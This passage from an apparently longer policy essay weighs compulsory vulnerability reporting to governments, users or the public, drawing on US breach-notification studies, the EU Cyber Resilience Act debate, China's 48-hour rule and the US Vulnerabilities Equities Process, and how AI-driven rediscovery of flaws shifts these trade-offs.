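Anthropic could have told the Philadelphia police about the false tip without helping any attacker. Reporting a flaw that has no fix is riskier, because whoever receives the report could use the flaw or let the details leak. A law can require a company to report to a government, the product's users or the public, and most arguments about compulsory reporting apply to only one of these recipients.

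| Who the company must tell | Main benefit | Main danger before there is a fix |
|---|---|---|
| A government | Officials can connect attacks on different companies and warn others | Someone breaks into the agency, or its own spies use the flaw |
| Users | They can switch off a feature or disconnect a machine | A customer passes the warning to attackers |
| The public | Buyers can avoid vendors that are slow to fix flaws | Every attacker hears about the flaw |

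### Why silence pays

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that criminals are using a flaw in its factory controllers. If it keeps quiet, it avoids bad publicity and can fix the flaw on its own schedule. No outside researcher knows about the flaw, so nobody can set a disclosure deadline. Voluntary schemes will tend to get reports from careful manufacturers, but the customers of careless manufacturers need warnings more.

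Users can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. If they know, they can often reduce the risk before a fix exists. In 2021, for example, most owners of exposed Kaseya servers took them offline. A factory could similarly disconnect a controller from the internet, or at least monitor it more closely.

Governments can also see patterns that no single company sees. Five manufacturers might each notice one odd attack without realising that all five products contain the same faulty library. An agency with all five reports could work this out and warn a sixth manufacturer. In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) oppose a compulsory American database but accept much of this argument. They note that American security companies can defend only against flaws that are already public or they have seen attackers use on their customers.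 Pooling reports would give defenders a significant advantage.

The case for telling the public before a fix is weaker, unless attacks are already so widespread that secrecy protects nobody. Disclosure after a fix is much less risky. If every vendor had to publish the dates on which it learned of a flaw and fixed it, a hospital comparing two infusion pumps would have some evidence of how quickly each maker fixes flaws. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Balancing risk*, a statement from a group of technology companies that opposes early reporting, suggests that governments could require such a timeline after the fix. The companies mean a report to officials, but a public one would help buyers more.

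### What American breach laws achieved

There is no good measurement yet of how vulnerability reporting laws affect attacks. The nearest evidence comes from US state laws that make companies tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. California's took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used the fact that states passed these laws at different times. It compared changes in the number of identity thefts reported to the Federal Trade Commission in states that had adopted a law and states that had not, using half-yearly figures from 2002 to 2009 and allowing for differences in income, unemployment and other fraud. It found that the laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%.

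The estimate is imprecise. In a longer working version, Romanosky and colleagues estimated the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. In an earlier draft, which used data only to 2007, they estimated it at about 2%, according to Schneier. Stricter laws had no greater effect than lenient ones.

It's also unclear what fell by 6.1%. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as identity theft caused by data breaches, but their figures include identity theft from every cause, such as stolen wallets. If breaches caused 35% of identity thefts, the highest share they cite, breach-related theft would have to fall by about 17% to bring the total down by 6.1%. That seems a lot, given how few people acted on the warnings. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims ignored the warning letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people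 affected took up free credit monitoring.

Later studies disagree. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Greenwood and Vaaler, 2023) found no fall in the number or size of breaches, and no long-term fall in the misuse of stolen data. Notification laws bring to light breaches that companies would otherwise have hidden, which could mask a fall in the number of breaches but doesn't explain the result for misuse.

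Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, separated the laws by who had to be told about a breach. Kesari compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft rates had followed a similar path beforehand.

| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
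| Fixed time limit for notifying people | −9.3% |
| No exception for breaches that the company considers low-risk | +4.9% |

Kesari can't show why telling regulators helps, though regulators have more expertise and resources than most consumers. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff also found less identity theft where companies had to tell regulators, but more where there were time limits. The evidence therefore gives some support for telling a government as well as the victims, and less for any particular deadline. The rise in the last row might mean that too many warnings lead people to ignore the important ones, but Kesari didn't test this.

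These studies don't cover the main risk of reporting an unfixed flaw, which is that the report could leak and help attackers. A leaked report about a factory controller could help someone attack every factory that uses that controller, whereas a letter telling people their data was stolen doesn't help anyone steal more of it. The breach laws are therefore useful evidence about the benefits of compulsory reporting, but not about whether those benefits outweigh the risks.

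### The experts' letter

On 3 October 2023, security experts wrote to European officials about the draft CRA and its 24-hour deadline. EFF, a digital-rights group that signed the letter, says there were 56 of them. They came from companies such as Google and Panasonic, which would have to file the reports, but also from Citizen Lab, which investigates spyware and has no products to protect. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023) gives the full text.

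The experts' first worry was that dozens of agencies would share a live database of unfixed flaws, which attackers would try to steal. Something similar had already happened to the NSA, which had kept a Windows flaw for its own use. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and a month later the WannaCry ransomware used that tool to spread.

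As with an embargo, the risk grows with the number of people who know. Suppose each agency has a 1% chance of a break-in in a given year. If a report goes to all 27 national teams and ENISA, the chance that at least one of them suffers a break-in is

1 − 0.99^28 = 25%

With one national team and ENISA, the risk is about 2%. The risk falls towards that figure if the first team delays sharing a report, but the European Commission's detailed rules never require a delay. All reports also pass through one platform, so a single break-in could expose many of them at once.

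The law limits what a thief would learn, because the reports contain few technical details and cover only flaws that attackers are already using. A stolen report would still be harmful, because many criminal gangs could start using a flaw that one spy agency had used on only a few targets. The experts also warned that a skilled person can sometimes work out a flaw just from knowing that it exists.

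Their second worry was that governments would use the reports for spying, and they asked for an explicit ban on this. EDRi's *Make vulnerability disclosure in the Cyber Resilience Act more secure, not less* (2023), a paper by civil-society groups, had already asked for one. The final law appears to contain no such ban. Its grounds for withholding a report from another country's team don't clearly cover a team that is competent but passes flaws to its own country's spies. A spy agency would gain less from these reports than from flaws the manufacturer doesn't know about, because the manufacturer is supposed to be writing a fix. But factories and hospitals can take months to install a fix, so the agency could still use the reports against them. The law should have included the ban, which would not have hindered honest governments.

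The third objection was that early reports would hinder repairs. The experts feared that manufacturers would become less willing to hear from researchers if every report triggered government notifications. The final law mostly deals with this by exempting flaws found through good-faith research, unless attackers are also using them. A national team coordinating disclosure can also wait for the finder and the manufacturer to agree before it tells other teams.

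The Cybersecurity Tech Accord complains that reporting takes up staff who should be working on the fix, and that no government agency can help write one. The first complaint is fair for a small manufacturer whose only security engineer has to do both jobs, but a short early warning is a minor burden for a large company. The second complaint is probably right about most agencies, but they can warn users and suggest temporary protections without writing code.

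The experts proposed that manufacturers report flaws within 72 hours after a fix becomes available. This would have prevented any store of unfixed flaws, but a manufacturer that never wrote a fix would never have had to report, and officials could not have warned anyone while attacks were going on. The final law's approach seems better for flaws under attack, if the platform is secure, but the experts' proposal is better for all other flaws and would also produce the record of repair times that buyers lack.

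### China's 48-hour rule

China's rule has few of these limits. Since 1 September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. Researchers may not publish exploit code, and they may publish details of a flaw before there is a fix only if they coordinate with the vendor and the ministry. The rule doesn't expressly require independent researchers to report to the ministry, but any vendor they tell must do so.

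In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud over the Log4Shell flaw. An Alibaba engineer had reported the flaw privately to the software's maintainers, but the company hadn't told the ministry. Cary and Del Rosso take this as a sign that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's software.

Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarises the Chinese government's stated aims as getting flaws patched promptly, releasing information about them responsibly and helping users take precautions. Cimpanu (2022), in *Microsoft says Chinese APTs used the most zero-days last year*, reports that the government told critics it wanted to have an accurate index of flaws and to stop companies from dodging responsibility for fixing them. European officials could defend the CRA in much the same terms.

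The rule requires the industry ministry to share the reports with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, China's national response centre. CNCERT/CC has its own database and publishes a list of the partners it shares data with. Cary and Del Rosso found three worrying names on that list: a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency; Topsec, an army contractor that investigators have linked to the theft of data from the American insurer Anthem; and a university centre that researches both attack and defence. Cary told PRI (2024) that it was as if American companies had to report flaws to CISA, and the CIA and NSA then became CISA's partners on the database.

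That these bodies use the reports in attacks is an inference. Cary and Del Rosso argue that the bodies would be negligent not to use them. This argument is persuasive about an intelligence agency's motives, but it isn't evidence of a particular attack.

Microsoft's evidence is about timing. In 2022 it reported that Chinese groups had used more zero-days over the previous year, and said the increase "likely reflects" the rule's first full year. SecurityWeek also quotes Microsoft's more cautious statement that the rule "might enable" parts of the government to stockpile flaws. Microsoft listed five zero-days as examples, but SolarWinds had fixed one of them, a flaw in its Serv-U software, in July 2021, before the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain that one.

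Cimpanu wasn't convinced by the others either, because the products on the list had a long history of serious flaws and Chinese agencies could buy exploits from private contractors. Annual counts also vary a lot. Mandiant, a security company, counted 81 exploited zero-days worldwide in 2021 and 55 in 2022. Those totals include attackers from every country, so they don't refute Microsoft's explanation, but they are a reason not to read much into a single year. The explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence for it.

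There are clearer signs that defenders have lost information. CNCERT/CC's public database listed a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems each year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. One foreign manufacturer told Cary and Del Rosso that it was sending its own flaws to the industry ministry but wasn't being told about flaws that others had found in its products. It was also receiving far fewer reports from China than before. CNCERT/CC may be waiting for fixes before it publishes. But if the ministry isn't passing reports to manufacturers, those fixes may never be made, and a power company in Europe could be running equipment with flaws that only Chinese officials know about.

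TechRadar's *Microsoft thinks China could be stockpiling cybercrime threats* cites another Atlantic Council study, which found that reports from China had declined while anonymous ones had increased. Some Chinese researchers may therefore still be reporting flaws abroad anonymously. American trade restrictions are another possible cause of the decline besides the rule, since they had already reduced reports from some Chinese companies.

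Compulsory reporting may have helped defenders inside China. If Chinese security companies can read all the reports, they can detect attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Cary and Del Rosso think this would be a real advantage over the American system, but they couldn't confirm who has access.

### The intelligence ministry's own database

Some of the strongest evidence about China concerns a different database, CNNVD, which is run by the Ministry of State Security. It predates the 2021 rule and doesn't depend on it. Companies choose to become partners and must then supply a minimum number of flaws each year. Cary and Del Rosso added up those minimums for the 151 partners in 2023 and calculated that the ministry receives at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. These totals come from the partnership terms, and no outsider has counted the actual submissions.

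In 2017 the security company Recorded Future compared publication dates and found that CNNVD had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while the ministry's hackers used them. This is stronger evidence of misuse than anything yet public about the 2021 rule. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the ministry exploits flaws submitted to the Chinese government, but it doesn't distinguish between databases.

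Hacking contests are another source. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked messages in which employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, discussed asking the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup contest. If the messages are genuine, the contractor's employees expected the police to have such flaws. But contestants had revealed those flaws to win prizes, so the messages don't show what happens to reports that companies must file.

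China therefore had several ways to collect flaws before it made reporting compulsory. The 2021 rule added the flaws that vendors find in their own products or hear about from researchers, which a government would otherwise struggle to get.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States doesn't make companies report flaws to its intelligence agencies, but those agencies find and buy flaws themselves, so they have the same conflict of interest as China's. If the NSA tells Microsoft about a flaw in Windows, American hospitals become safer and the NSA loses a way into foreign computers.

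The government settles such conflicts through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which it developed in 2008 and 2009. The public first saw a censored version in 2016, after EFF requested it under freedom of information law. Under the fuller rules that the government published in 2017, a decision goes through these steps:

1. An agency that finds a flaw notifies the secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it secret.
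2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they disagree, they have seven business days to look for a compromise.
4. If they can't find one, the Equities Review Board votes. An agency that loses can contest the result.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency should tell the vendor within seven business days where possible.

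The board includes the CIA, the NSA and the military, but also the departments of Commerce, Energy, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want flaws fixed. Its members are supposed to consider how widely people use the product, how much they depend on it and how serious the flaw is.

The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives defenders a formal say in whether the government discloses a flaw, which China's published rules don't appear to do. But outsiders can't judge how well it works, because the government doesn't reveal how many flaws it keeps or for how long. Agencies can also leave out a flaw if they bought it under an agreement that forbids sharing, which gives an agency that wants to avoid the process a reason to sign such agreements. The NSA runs the secretariat, which may give it extra influence. Britain's GCHQ has a similar process, which an independent commissioner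 has overseen since 2022. An outside overseer with access to the secret cases seems the most practical improvement to the American process, since publishing the cases would reveal the flaws.

The conflict would be worse under compulsory reporting. A company that distrusts the Equities Process can fix its own flaws without telling the government, but under a rule like China's it would have to report them first. Any country that makes companies report unfixed flaws should therefore keep those reports out of such a process, as CISA promises to do with voluntary reports.

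### What frequent rediscovery changes

AI tools make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and this weakens the case for governments keeping flaws secret. At the rate RAND measured in 2017, an agency that held a flaw for a year had about a 6% chance that someone else would find it and make it public. If others now find half of all flaws in popular software within 90 days, and the rate stays steady, the chance that someone else finds it within a year is

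1 − 0.5^(365/90) = 94%

An agency that keeps such a flaw secret is almost certainly leaving its own country's hospitals open to attack by others. The Equities Process should therefore favour disclosure much more often, at least for software that many people are searching for flaws. But if flaws are easy to find, agencies could be tempted to use each one quickly and find another, and a decision that takes several weeks would then come too late.

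Rediscovery has mixed effects on the argument about stores of unfixed flaws. If vendors and attackers are finding the same flaws anyway, a stolen database loses its value sooner, but a thief also needs less information to exploit the flaws in it. The experts worried about skilled people in 2023, but by 2026 someone with much less skill could use an AI model to search the product named in a report for the flaw it described. Leaving out technical details, one of the CRA's main concessions to its critics, therefore protects less than it did when negotiators agreed to it.

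The option of delaying a report is easier to defend. Even at the high rate of rediscovery, someone else has only about a 2% chance of finding a flaw during a three-day delay. If a manufacturer expects to release a fix within 72 hours, waiting for it before telling 26 more countries is usually sensible. A two-month delay would be hard to justify, because the chance rises to 37% and at least one attacker already has the flaw.

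A duty to report every discovery, as in China, also becomes harder to operate as discoveries increase. Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws to open-source maintainers by November 2026. A ministry that received all such reports within 48 hours would need staff to sort them, and maintainers who already lack time to write fixes would have to fill in government forms too. The CRA avoids most of this work by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are exploiting, though these reports will also increase if AI tools help attackers exploit more flaws.

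Users have the most to gain from earlier warnings, since a vendor can no longer assume that staying silent will keep a flaw secret for long. The wording of a warning also matters more, because naming a feature to switch off shows an attacker's AI model where to search. Broader advice, such as "Disconnect this controller from the internet until Friday", reveals very little about the flaw, so vendors should give it whenever their customers can follow it.
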